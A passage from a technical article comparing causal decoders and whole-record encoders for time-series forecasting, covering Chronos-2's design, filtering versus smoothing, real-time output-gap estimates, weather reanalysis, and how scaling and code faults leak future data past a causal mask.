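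$$w^{(\ell)} = w^{(\ell-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - w^{(\ell-1)} x_i\big)\, x_i^\top$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and outcome of example $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each layer computes the errors on all $n$ examples and reduces them. With enough layers, the estimate reaches the least-squares solution, the best linear fit to the examples.

With a causal mask, the sum at example $j$ stops at $j$, so every position has its own estimate. The early positions have few examples and poor estimates, and their errors feed into the later ones. As layers are added, the estimates approach those of a procedure that goes through the examples once, in order, and corrects only for the newest:

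$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{y_{j+1} - w_j x_{j+1}}{\lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2}\, x_{j+1}^\top$$

The corrections do not shrink as examples accumulate, so the estimate may never settle on the best fit, even with unlimited data.

If every input in the six-month example is 1, the task is to estimate one constant level from the four months of history. Least squares gives their average, 115, while the causal procedure moves all the way to the newest figure each time and ends at 130. The average would be the better forecast if sales fluctuated around a fixed level, but in the example sales rise and the next figure is 180, so 130 is closer. Ding and colleagues assume a relationship that stays the same across all the examples, which is reasonable for temperature and demand over 40 days but not for a series whose behaviour drifts.

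In their experiments, the advantage extended beyond the simplified network to ordinary 24-layer transformers with softmax, which learned from 40 examples with 16 inputs each. For linear relationships, the mean squared error on new queries was 0.0025 with prefix attention and 0.016 with causal attention. For nonlinear ones, it was 0.00009 and 0.0029. They also pretrained language models from scratch with each mask. At the largest size, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 39.5% with the prefix mask and 30.5% with the causal one. Both models were trained to fill in missing spans of text, which may have favored the prefix mask because the method comes from the T5 family, whose encoders are bidirectional.

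### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2 is a history-only encoder with 120 million parameters. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it works. Suppose a shop has 64 days of records and wants sales forecasts for the next 32. The model receives a row of numbers for each variable, covering both the history and the forecast period:

| Row | 64 days of history | 32 days to forecast | Flag for those 32 days |
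|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (the target) | observed values | zeros | 0 |
| Customer count | observed values | zeros | 0 |
| Planned promotions | observed values | planned values | 1 |

The customer count and the promotions are covariates, variables that may help predict the target. The promotion plan already exists, so it can provide values for the forecast period. Whether such values are actually known in advance is a separate question about the data.

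Before applying attention, the software rescales each row using the mean and standard deviation of its history alone. It then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values much like a logarithm. A zero then represents the historical average, so the model needs the flag to distinguish an unknown day from an average one. Each day also has a time index giving its distance from the forecast point.

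The software cuts the history and the forecast period of each row into separate patches of 16 days, so no patch straddles the forecast point. In the example, each row has four history patches and two future ones, with a separator between them. A small network turns the 48 numbers of each patch (16 values, 16 time indices and 16 flags) into one vector.

Two kinds of attention layer then alternate. Time attention works along a row and is fully bidirectional, so every patch of the sales row can draw on every other, including the empty ones. Group attention works across rows at one patch position at a time, so the empty sales patch for the first 16 days can draw on the promotions planned for those days. After another round of time attention, those promotions can also affect the forecast for the following 16 days. Users decide which rows form a group: a target with its covariates, several targets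 that move together, or the same product in many shops. They can also put an entire batch of series into one group, but all the series must then stop at the same forecast point. Otherwise, one shop's June sales could leak into another's forecast for May.

The model converts the vectors of the empty sales patches into 21 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99% level, for each of the 32 days, and the software then reverses the scaling. All of this takes one pass. The model accepts up to 8,192 steps of history and forecasts up to 1,024 steps at once.

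*Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) describes another encoder, which fills the forecast period with learned mask vectors instead of zeros and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution instead of quantiles.

Chronos-2 trains on the same task it performs in use. Each training example has a history of random length followed by a hidden stretch, and the loss covers only the target values in that stretch. The hidden stretch always comes at the end, so the objection that encoders learn to fill gaps using data on both sides does not apply.

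### Why the placeholders may attend to each other

The empty patches exchange information in both directions, so the forecast for month 5 can draw on the position for month 6. This is harmless, because the whole computation has the form

$$\hat{y}_{T+1:T+H} = F\big(y_{1:T},\ x_{1:T+H}\big)$$

where $y$ is the target, $x$ the covariates, $T$ the forecast point and $H$ the number of steps to forecast. The true values of $y$ after $T$ appear nowhere on the right-hand side. Replace the actual figures for months 5 and 6 with any others, and the forecast stays the same. What the position for month 6 contributes to month 5 is a provisional estimate derived from the history and the known covariates.

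This kind of attention would be invalid if the slots held the true values during training, as they do in ordinary next-step prediction. That design needs a stricter mask, such as the one in *Learning from Points and Patches*, which stops historical positions from attending to target positions and lets targets attend only to earlier targets.

With full attention, every position can use the placeholders, so asking for a longer forecast can change the forecast for month 5 even though the model has received no new information. A causal decoder that fills its horizon with placeholders, as in contiguous patch masking, does not have this problem.

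### The cost of re-encoding

Over 64 forecast points, running an encoder afresh each time took 43 times as many links as a causal decoder's single pass. The gap widens as the record grows. With a forecast after each of $n$ positions, the number of links, or position pairs, per attention layer is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6} \text{ (encoder)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} k = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \text{ (causal decoder)}.$$

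For 1,000 successive forecast points, the encoder computes attention over about 334 million pairs of positions and the decoder over about 0.5 million. For $n$ forecast points the ratio is $(2n+1)/3$, which is 667 here. The other operations in each layer work on one position at a time, and the encoder applies them to 500,500 positions, compared with 1,000 for the decoder.

This matters most when forecasts are frequent, as in monitoring a sensor every second, or when a researcher tests a model at every point of a long record. It also rules out using ENTP to train large language models, as Ewer and colleagues concede. Song and colleagues designed CASTLE with this problem in mind and found an equivalent formula that avoids computing the updated keys separately for every prefix.

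For a shop that forecasts daily, the ratio hardly matters because the encoder runs over the history only once a day. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. At that rate, daily forecasts for 100,000 products would take about 13 minutes.

Patching also reduces the computation. With patches of 16 steps, a history of 1,000 steps has 63 positions, and forecasting after every step involves about 1.3 million pairs instead of 334 million, leaving aside the placeholders. Patching can also make a decoder's cache less useful. If the software counts patches back from the newest step, as Chronos-2 does, each new step shifts all the boundaries, and a decoder that worked this way could not reuse its stored keys and values until 16 steps had passed.

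Bidirectional encoders need not lose all of a decoder's training efficiency either. Decoders train efficiently because each pass produces forecasts from many prefixes of a series. Chronos-2 trains on only one forecast point per example, but each example can cover up to 64 future patches. Ansari and colleagues trained it on four A100 graphics processors, with 2.1 million updates, each on a batch of 512 series.

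## The case for reading the whole record: analysis after the fact

Many questions about a dated record concern the past. An engineer may want to know what a broken sensor would have read last Tuesday, and a shop owner may want to know in which month sales moved to a higher level. A hospital may want to label every past stay in which a patient had an infection, and a bank may search last year's transactions for fraud. All of these analyses can properly use later data, so whole-record encoders suit them. In the six-month example, an analyst dating the rise in sales should use month 6 as well as month 5.

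### Filtering and smoothing

Engineers distinguished filtering from smoothing long before transformers existed. Filtering estimates a system's current state from past and present measurements, while smoothing estimates a past state from measurements taken before and after it. Kalman published the standard filter in 1960, and Rauch, Tung and Striebel published a widely used smoother in 1965. Their smoother runs Kalman's filter forward through the record, then works backward from the end, correcting each earlier estimate. At any position, a causal decoder has the same data as a filter, and a whole-record encoder has the same data as a smoother.

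A small example shows how much the later data are worth. Suppose a level $x$ takes a random step each day, and each day's measurement $y$ is the level plus a random error:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_t) = \mathrm{Var}(v_t) = 1$$

Let $P$ be the error variance of the filtered estimate of today's level. By tomorrow the level will have taken another step, so the same estimate then has error variance $P + 1$. Tomorrow's measurement provides an independent estimate with error variance 1. When two independent estimates are combined in the best way, the reciprocals of their error variances add up. After many days $P$ stops changing, which gives

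$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P+1} + 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P^2 + P - 1 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618$$

The smoother can also use the later measurements. A random walk looks the same in reverse, so the later measurements alone estimate today's level with error variance $P + 1 = 1.618$. Adding the reciprocals again gives $1/0.618 + 1/1.618 = 2.236$, and the smoothed error variance is $1/2.236 = 0.447$. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

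| Measurements used to estimate the level on day *t* | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Before *t* only | 1.618 |
| Before and after *t*, with day *t* missing | 0.809 |
| Up to and including *t* (filtering) | 0.618 |
| Up to and including *t* + 1 | 0.472 |
| All days (smoothing) | 0.447 |

Later data reduce the error variance most when a day's measurement is missing, halving it from 1.618 to 0.809. When the day has a measurement, later data reduce the variance by 28%, and most of that reduction comes from the next day's data.

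### Why a smoothed level is not a valid forecasting feature

The best forecast of tomorrow's measurement is today's filtered level. Its error variance is 2.618, the sum of 0.618 from uncertainty about today's level, 1 from the level's next step, and 1 from the next measurement error.

Suppose a researcher smooths the whole record first and then uses the smoothed level on day $t$ to forecast the measurement on day $t+1$. The error variance appears to fall by 41%, to 1.553. But the smoothed level is a weighted average of all the measurements, with a weight of 0.447 on day $t$ and 0.171 on each of the two neighbouring days, so the "forecast" already includes 17% of the number it is supposed to predict. No valid forecast can have an error variance below 2, because even someone who knew the level on day $t$ exactly could not predict the next step or the next measurement error.

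A flexible model can exploit the mistake further. The smoothed level is a weighted average of the filtered level (72%) and an estimate from later measurements alone (28%). If the model has both levels as inputs, it can subtract the filtered part and recover that estimate, in which tomorrow's measurement has a weight of 0.618. The apparent error variance then drops to 0.382. In live use there are no later measurements, so the smoothed level equals the filtered level, and the error variance of both forecasts returns to 2.618.

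Researchers can make the same mistake with a whole-record encoder. A common way to reuse a pretrained encoder is to run it once over each record, save the hidden state at every position (the list of numbers that the network holds there after its last layer), and train a small model on these features. This is fine for labelling past events. If the small model has to forecast, however, the hidden state at position $t$ may already contain the answer, and it is harder to notice there than in a weighted average. The correct procedure is:

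1. For each forecast point $t$, cut the record after $t$ and compute any scaling from what remains.
2. Run the encoder on the shortened record and take the hidden state at position $t$, or an average over positions 1 to $t$.
3. Train the forecasting model on these features, and test it at later forecast points with features made in the same way.

Cutting each record off at the forecast point turns the whole-record encoder into a history-only encoder, but the encoder must then run again for each history. If it has only processed complete records, it may also need some fine-tuning on shortened ones. A causal decoder avoids the repeated runs because it is prefix-invariant, meaning that later events don't change its representations of earlier ones.

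A model's inputs must stop at the forecast point, but its training targets may use later data. A researcher can smooth an old record and train a model to estimate each day's smoothed level from the measurements up to that day. This is valid if all the data used to compute the targets were available before the first forecast point in the test.

### The output gap in real time and in hindsight

The output gap is the difference between an economy's output and its long-run trend. Policymakers who want to stabilise the economy need to know the gap now, but economists can estimate it much better years later. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) measured the difference between real-time and later estimates for the United States from 1966 to 1997. They applied eight methods, first to the figures available in each quarter and then to the whole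 record as it stood in early 2000.

One of the methods was the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth trend through a series. Engineers would call it a smoother and economists call it a two-sided filter, because each trend value in the middle of the record draws on quarters before and after it. For the latest quarter, no later data exist yet. The real-time and final gaps had a correlation of 0.49 and opposite signs in 41% of quarters. The root-mean-square revision was 1.83 percentage points, larger than the final gap's standard deviation of 1.65 points. Around business-cycle peaks, the final estimate was on average 2.38 points above the real-time one.

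Statistical agencies also revise their published figures, which could have caused these changes. To separate the two effects, Orphanides and van Norden computed a third series from the final figures, using only the quarters up to each date. Later quarters accounted for most of the revision, with a typical difference of 1.60 points, compared with 0.66 points for revised figures.

The revisions measure an improvement only to the extent that the final estimates are better. With a crude method such as a straight-line trend, they may not be. In real time, that method indicated an extreme slump at the trough of the 1975 recession, but its final estimate put output roughly on trend. If the model is correct, the variance of the revision exactly equals the filtered error variance minus the smoothed error variance, as given in the appendix. In the random-walk example, this is 0.618 − 0.447 = 0.171.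 The revision variance is therefore a lower bound on the real-time error variance, because it leaves out the error that remains even in hindsight.

Orphanides and van Norden then tested the output gap as a forecasting feature in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* (2004). Many of the after-the-fact gaps looked quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates of the same measures did not do nearly as well. Someone who saw only the after-the-fact result would expect a policymaker to forecast inflation much better than is possible. *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later re-examination of the central bank's own estimates, found that their downward bias of the 1980s has disappeared, but the revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

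### Weather reanalysis and GraphCast

In reanalysis, meteorologists reconstruct past weather by combining old observations with a physical model. The best-known reanalysis dataset, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It blends 12 hours of observations with short-range forecasts from the previous update, as *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes. The 12-hour windows run from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so the state labelled midnight draws on observations from up to nine hours later. These later observations improve the reconstruction, but a forecast that starts from the midnight state then benefits from data nobody had at midnight.

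GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, trains on ERA5 and starts its forecasts from it. It is a graph neural network rather than a transformer, but ERA5's use of later observations would affect any architecture. *GraphCast* (2022) compares the model with HRES, ECMWF's main operational forecast, whose starting states use observations from up to three hours after the nominal time. To make the comparison fair, the researchers started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also uses observations from no more than three hours ahead. They scored the forecasts every 12 hours so that the same limit applied to the target states. The model tested on 2018 had trained only on data up to 2017.

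GraphCast's forecasts were visibly better when they started at midnight or noon, and the improvement persisted at longer lead times. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for weather models, reports a difference of up to 5% of the root mean square error.

The three-hour reach is not leakage in an operational forecast, because HRES forecasts appear 5.75 to 7 hours after their nominal start, when the observations from the first three hours have already arrived. The forecast point is the time the forecast comes out, not its nominal start. A window reaching nine hours ahead would not have closed by then, so using it would delay the forecast. WeatherBench 2 nevertheless starts its forecasts at midnight and noon, because some important baselines exist only for those times. To compensate, Rasp and colleagues include forecasts that ECMWF's physical model made from ERA5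 states. These forecasts have the same advantage as those from the machine-learning models.

The windows also affect the training task. With six-hour steps, the states at midnight and 06:00 come from the same window, but those at 06:00 and noon come from different windows. Changes within a window vary less than changes between windows. GenCast, a weather model that produces a range of possible forecasts, therefore uses 12-hour steps, so the target always comes from the next window (*GenCast*, 2023).

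### Filling gaps and finding anomalies

Imputation, the filling of gaps in a series, is the most direct use of later data. In *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025) compared methods on about 1.3 million four-week windows from 33 datasets. They removed 50% or 70% of the points at random, or two or four whole days. The best method was TabPFN-TS, which treats a series as a table with a row for each time step and columns for the date and for daily and weekly cycles. A pretrained transformer then predicts the missing values from the observed rows before and after them. Its mean absolute error was 0.293 standard deviations, compared with 0.386 for SAITS, a model trained separately on each dataset, and 0.506 for a straight line across the gap. CSDI and TimesNet, also trained on each dataset, did worse than the straight line.

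Long gaps are harder to fill because the nearest observations on either side are further away. On French electricity consumption, the error of TabPFN-TS rose from 0.037 with half the points missing at random to 0.178 with four days missing. Related measurements from within the gap can greatly reduce the error. For French solar power with four days missing, sunlight data cut it from 0.190 to 0.049.

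Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia (2026), in *TS-ICL*, reduced the error further with a model of 27 million parameters. On the same 33 datasets, its error was 17% lower than that of TabICLv2-TS, another table-based model, and it ran about 50 times as fast. They trained it by hiding either scattered points and stretches in the middle of a series, to teach imputation, or everything after some date, to teach forecasting. The same network can therefore fill gaps in a past record or predict future values, depending on which values the user supplies. Most leading forecasting models, including Chronos-2, have no built-in way to fill gaps.

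These benchmarks do not isolate the value of later data. The only baselines restricted to the past are simple rules, such as repeating the last observed value, and no study here trained a causal and a bidirectional version of the same imputation model. *Learning from Points and Patches* reports that its hybrid model, which includes bidirectional layers, had the lowest average imputation error on six benchmarks. On five anomaly detection benchmarks, the model's average F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were right, was 89.0%, compared with 80.5% for Anomaly Transformer, an older specialised model. This comparison does not isolate the value of later data either, because the two models differ in much more than their masks. *FlexCast* (2026) reports that TimesBERT, another bidirectional model, learned by filling in hidden patches from 260 billion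 time points and does well on classification, imputation and anomaly detection.

### Labelling finished texts

Language researchers have run the controlled comparisons that are missing for time series. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share an architecture and training data and differ only in the mask and the training task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Encoders were also better at retrieving relevant passages, while decoders were better on average at text-generation tasks.

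Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models and gave all of them bidirectional attention during fine-tuning. Their results therefore show the effect of pretraining alone. These are the scores for models with 610 million parameters, with 40% of the words hidden in masked pretraining:

| Task | Masked prediction | Next-step prediction |
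|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 |
| Classifying texts | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| Retrieving documents | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 |

Much of the large gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the causally pretrained model scored 0.4 and the model with masked pretraining scored 39.9. On SQuAD, a more standard test, the scores were 69.4 and 77.8. Masked pretraining had no advantage in labelling individual words, which is the closest of these tasks to labelling events in a record. Both models could use later words after fine-tuning, so this result does not show that those words are useless for labelling.

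The two groups disagree about converting a decoder into an encoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got their best results by training with next-step prediction first and masked prediction afterwards. Weller and colleagues found that converted decoders did not catch up with models trained as encoders from the start. Both groups gave the converted models about 50 billion tokens of masked training, but this was a third of all training in the first study and about 2% in the second. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-step prediction had an advantage in the first study, which was smaller, because it learns from every token, and this matters most when data are limited. That seems plausible, since the causal models in that study led early in training before the masked models overtook them on most tasks.

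### Analysis while the record is still growing

Causal models remain useful for analysis when the answer is needed before later data arrive. For example, a pump monitor has to raise the alarm while someone can still switch the pump off. One common method is to forecast each measurement and flag those that fall far from their forecasts. In the random-walk example, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.618 (the square root of 2.618), so a threshold of three standard deviations would flag any measurement more than 4.85 from its forecast. A causal decoder with a key-value cache can check each new measurement with little computation.

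If a short delay is acceptable, the monitor can wait for some later data. In the example, waiting one day reduces the error variance of the level from 0.618 to 0.472, which is 85% of the reduction from waiting indefinitely. A bank can use the rest of the day's transactions if it reviews suspicious payments the next morning, but not if it has to approve a payment in seconds.

Some questions about the past also call for a causal model, because they concern what people could have known at the time. A hospital counting last year's infections should use the whole record, but to judge whether a physician should have recognised an infection on the day of discharge, it needs an estimate from the data available that day.

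## Does a causal mask keep future information out of the model?

A causal mask restricts only attention. The software rescales the series before attention starts, and many newer models also contain layers that pass information between positions without attention. The proof of prefix invariance assumed that neither input preparation nor any other layer mixes later values into earlier positions. A careless choice of scaling or a programming error can break that assumption even when the mask works correctly.

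### How scaling gives away the next value

Sales may be in the thousands and temperatures in the tens, so forecasting models first rescale each series, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For the window 2, 4, 3, 11, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so the scaled values are −0.85, −0.28, −0.57 and 1.70.

Values scaled this way always sum to zero. The first three sum to −1.70, so the fourth must be 1.70. A causal decoder predicting the fourth value from the first three can learn to add them and reverse the sign. Converting 1.70 back to the original units gives 11, although nothing about 2, 4 and 3 suggests such a jump. The mask cannot prevent this because, although position 3 draws only on positions 1 to 3, the scaled values there already contain information about the fourth value.

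Dividing by the standard deviation reveals more about later values. The squares of $n$ scaled values always sum to $n$, which is 4 here. After only two values, a model could calculate that the last two must sum to 1.13 and their squares to 3.20. Only −0.57 and 1.70 satisfy both conditions, so only their order remains unknown.

In a longer window, the clue is mostly about averages. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the scaled values, the average of those after position $t$ is

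$$\frac{1}{n-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n} z_i = -\frac{1}{n-t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i$$

When a window of 1,024 values has a mean of zero, the average of the last 512 is exactly the negative of the average of the first 512. Graf, Ortner and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlowState* that a model therefore learns to expect positive values after receiving mostly negative ones.

Scaling by the first three values alone removes the clue. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so they become −1.22, 1.22 and 0 whether the next value is 11 or 3.

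This leak can occur only if the window extends past the forecast point. It does when a decoder trains on every position in one pass, or when a researcher collects test forecasts from every position in the same way. In live use, the window stops at the forecast point, so the clue is missing, and a model that learned to rely on it may forecast worse than its training results suggested.

### Three ways to set the scale

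A history-only encoder runs afresh at each forecast point, so it can compute the mean and standard deviation from only the history available there. A decoder could do the same, but it would lose its computational advantage. Each new patch changes the mean, which changes the scaled values of every earlier patch. The stored keys and values then can't be reused, and one pass can no longer cover many forecast points, as Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) show in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* Developers of decoders therefore choose among three kinds of statistics.

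Whole-window statistics come from all the values in the window, as in the example above. They take little compute but leak future information during training. Prefix statistics come from the start of the window and apply to all of it. TimesFM uses the first patch, and Moirai 2.0 uses the first 30% of the series. Nothing leaks as long as training skips forecasts within the prefix. Running statistics give each patch the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the end of that patch. The software then converts each forecast back to the original units with the statistics from its forecast point.

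The table applies all three to the example, with one value per patch and a prefix of two values.

| Statistics | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-window | −0.85 | −0.28 | −0.57 | 1.70 |
| Prefix | −1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.70 |

Both safe methods have a drawback. With prefix statistics, a series that moves away from its opening level produces normalised values far outside the usual range, such as the 8 here. Liu and colleagues warn that this can destabilise training, so they discard series whose last 70% differs too much from the first 30%. Moirai 2.0 therefore trains on fewer series with large changes of level, though users will surely give it such series. Running statistics keep the values in range but put each patch on a different scale. The jump to 11 becomes 1.70, not much more than the 1 assigned to the ordinary value 4.

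### Does the leak make forecasts worse?

Vilhes and colleagues trained six versions of a causal transformer with about 300 million parameters, using the same architecture and training data for all six. For each kind of statistics, they trained one version with the compression of extreme values that Chronos-2 uses and one without it. They tested the models on about 115,000 signals, with 128 to 512 steps of history in the main comparison and horizons of up to 512 steps.

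The two whole-window versions reached the lowest training loss but did not forecast best. Across all the tests, prefix statistics without compression and running statistics with compression gave the best forecasts. The prefix version was better with 128 steps of history, and the running version was better with more. Choosing the scaling by training loss would have meant using a leaking version and getting worse forecasts overall.

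The results on individual datasets are less consistent. On GIFT-Eval, the only test data that did not resemble the training data, the whole-window versions had the lowest absolute and squared errors until the history reached 1,024 steps. At that length, the running version with compression had lower errors. The running versions also failed badly on GIFT-Eval with 512 steps of history and horizons beyond 288 steps, as measured by MASE (mean absolute scaled error). MASE divides a forecast's error by that of a simple baseline so that different series can be compared.

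Graf and colleagues found a small but clear benefit from running statistics. A three-million-parameter version of their model FlowState had a MASE of 0.725 on GIFT-Eval with running statistics and 0.738 with whole-window ones. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was only 0.0007. FlowState is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the series forward instead of using attention. But it learns from up to 4,076 forecast points per series in parallel, so whole-window scaling exposes it to the same leak.

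In an older experiment, the leak made almost no difference. Kuciński, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2024), in *tsGT*, trained a small causal decoder that writes each value as three digits. They divided each window by its mean absolute value without subtracting anything. This also leaks future information, because the scaled magnitudes must average 1. For example, dividing 2, 4, 3 and 11 by their mean of 5 gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 2.2, so the first three scaled values reveal the fourth. On the electricity consumption of 321 customers, the root mean square error was 0.062 with the whole-window mean and 0.063 with a running mean. The only significant difference, in the loss for the 99% quantile, favoured the leaking version. They kept that version, which was also simpler to code. Electricity use follows strong daily cycles, so a clue about the window's average may add little to what a model can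 already predict.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the leak. Switching from whole-window to running statistics also makes the scaled series less smooth and bases the early scales on fewer values, and both effects could hide some of the benefit of removing the leak. How much the leak harms forecasts therefore remains uncertain. It more clearly makes training loss a poor measure of forecasting ability, because the scaled inputs contain information about the values the model is trained to predict.

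### Hiding values from the scaler

When a model trains on hidden gaps, the software needs to hide values before computing the scale. If it hides the 11 first, the mean of the remaining values is 3. If it computes the mean first, it gets 5, and the leak returns even though the model never receives the 11. Replacing the 11 with a zero and counting that zero gives a mean of 2.25, which leaks nothing but distorts the scale.

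Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained the Toto 2.0 architectures from scratch with contiguous patch masking and hid the masked values from the scaler so that scaling would not leak them to the model. Their recipe for single-value forecasts still uses the standard deviation of the full series, including the hidden values, as a weight in the training loss. The model never receives this weight as an input, so it cannot use it to infer the hidden values. The weight does distort the recorded losses, so they compare models only by their errors on held-out series.

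A causal decoder must also compute the scale at each position only from values that are both visible and earlier, because visible patches often follow a hidden gap. Suppose the software hides the 3 and scales by the visible values 2, 4 and 11. The scaled values again sum to zero, so the first two determine the scaled 11.

### Testing the whole computation

Since the mask covers only part of the computation, a test has to cover all of it. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe a layer-by-layer version of the test that changes only the later inputs:

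1. Make a random sequence of $T$ tokens and a copy that differs only in the last token.
2. Run the model on both with the key-value cache switched off, and record the output of every layer at every position.
3. For each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs, leaving out the last position.
4. If all these differences are zero, the model passes. Otherwise, the leak starts at the first layer with a nonzero difference.

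For layer $\ell$ with outputs $h$ and $h'$ in the two runs, step 3 computes

$$\Delta_\ell = \max_{t < T} \left| h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t'^{(\ell)} \right|$$

In correct models, the two runs' outputs at the earlier positions differed by exactly zero, because both runs perform the same arithmetic there. Testing a model with 135 million parameters took at most half a second on an ordinary processor.

Kim and colleagues checked the test by planting eight kinds of fault at three depths in eight language models, for a total of 192 trials. One fault moved a layer's output one position earlier, another added the average over all positions, and another rescaled the output with statistics from the whole sequence. The test identified the faulty layer in every trial. Inspecting the models' mask settings revealed none of the faults.

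That second result is less surprising than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues planted every fault in the output of a layer. The mask settings stay correct there, so inspecting them could not have found the faults. The trials therefore can't be used to estimate how often mask inspection fails in practice, but they are evidence that a model can leak with a correct mask. Two of the eight models had no attention mask to inspect. Kim and colleagues had also run into such faults by accident in their own models. In one case, two alignment steps that were each correct combined to expose one future token, and the usual training figures looked normal.

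Simpler tests can be enough. In a comparison on 96 of these faults, checking only the model's final outputs detected every one, though it could not identify which layer was responsible. Shuffling the second half of a sequence and checking the loss on the first half missed 25. Nearly all of the missed faults reached only one position ahead, so the shuffled half never affected the positions that the test scored.

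### Real faults in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

Kim and colleagues also found real leaks in the released code of two language models, Zyphra's Zamba2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. Both combine attention with state-space layers. To save time, the software splits the sequence into chunks, of 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, and gives each chunk a summary of the chunks before it. When adding up the contributions to that summary, the code summed along the wrong axis of a table of chunk pairs, so the summary could include contributions from the chunk itself and later ones.

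The first chunk always starts with an empty summary, which the error cannot affect. In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 altered earlier outputs only from position 256 onwards. Short tests miss the fault because a sequence that fits into one chunk involves no summary of earlier chunks. Kim and colleagues had first tested sequences of 48 tokens, which are too short for the fault to appear. In Nemotron-H, the difference between the two runs was exactly zero at lengths of 64, 127 and 128, and 0.74 at 192. A test sequence must therefore be longer than every chunk or window in the model. A forecasting model that reads patches of 32 steps would need 8,192 time steps to fill one chunk of 256 positions.

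Kim and colleagues had already reported the leak in Zamba2, but they predicted the one in Nemotron-H from the source code before testing that model. They compared six implementations of the chunked computation with the reference version, and only these two differed from it. Replacing the faulty lines brought the difference to exactly zero in both models. The lines are identical in the two models, so this is one copied error. It affects the standard code that runs when optional faster routines are missing. Kim and colleagues could not test those routines, so a production server that uses them may be unaffected. They tested about twenty language models, chosen for variety, and no forecasting models, so their work does not show how common such faults are.

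A model can also pass the test falsely. Three models from the Falcon-H1 family showed no difference at any layer, even after Kim and colleagues planted faults in them, because the models as loaded gave the same output for any input. A pass therefore counts only if the same loaded model fails once the tester plants a fault. Two other models showed differences of about 0.00001. To find out whether these were leaks or rounding, Kim and colleagues varied the size of the change to the input. The difference grew more than a hundredfold in Zamba2 but stayed flat in those two models, which suggests that their differences came from rounding.

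The test of a forecasting model should start from the raw series so that it also covers the scaling. In the example, changing the 11 to a 3 moves the first three values, scaled with whole-window statistics, from −0.85, −0.28 and −0.57 to −1.41, 1.41 and 0, which exposes the leak. If the model uses prefix statistics, the tester should change only values after the prefix.

### The equivalent test for encoders

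A bidirectional encoder would fail this test by design, because later history is supposed to change its representation of earlier history. Only its forecast has to stay the same. The equivalent test is:

1. Take a complete past record, choose a forecast point, and run the whole program on it, from raw data to forecast.
2. Replace every target value after the forecast point with a very different one, and do the same for covariates that nobody could have known in advance. Keep the dates, the horizon and the planned covariates.
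3. Run the program again. The two forecasts must be identical.
4. Change a value before the forecast point and check that the forecast now changes. Then deliberately compute the scale from the full record and check that the test fails.

The horizon has to stay fixed because a longer one can legitimately change an encoder's forecast. The program should also receive the complete record. If the tester removes the later values by hand, the program will pass even if its own cutting step has an error. A correct implementation of Chronos-2 should pass, because Ansari and colleagues keep unknown future values out of both its scaling and its inputs.

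Each pair of runs checks only one forecast point, so the tester should repeat the test at several points, including some where the history has gaps. The same test works for a decoder, but one pair of runs can then check every position before the change.

### Series that end on different dates

When a model forecasts several series together, information can leak from one series to another. Chronos-2's group attention works across series, and Ansari and colleagues build its mask from group labels. The mask blocks attention between groups but does not compare dates.

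Suppose shop A's history ends on 31 May and shop B's on 30 June. Because Chronos-2 counts its patches back from the end of each history, A's last patch covers the second half of May and B's covers the second half of June. Both patches have the same position, so A's forecast for June can draw on B's June sales. If a June heatwave raised sales in both shops, A's forecast will look better than any forecast made on 31 May could have been. This can easily happen in a test on old data, but not in live use on 31 May, when B's June sales do not exist yet. The worst case is when a researcher cuts the same series at the end of May and again at the end of June, then puts both copies in one group, because the longer copy contains the June values the model is supposed to forecast for the shorter one.

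In a bidirectional encoder, future data can leak from one series to another even when their patches are aligned by date. B's patch for late May first draws on B's June patches through attention along time. A's patch for late May then draws on B's late-May patch through group attention and picks up the June data indirectly. All the histories in a Chronos-2 group therefore have to stop at the same moment.

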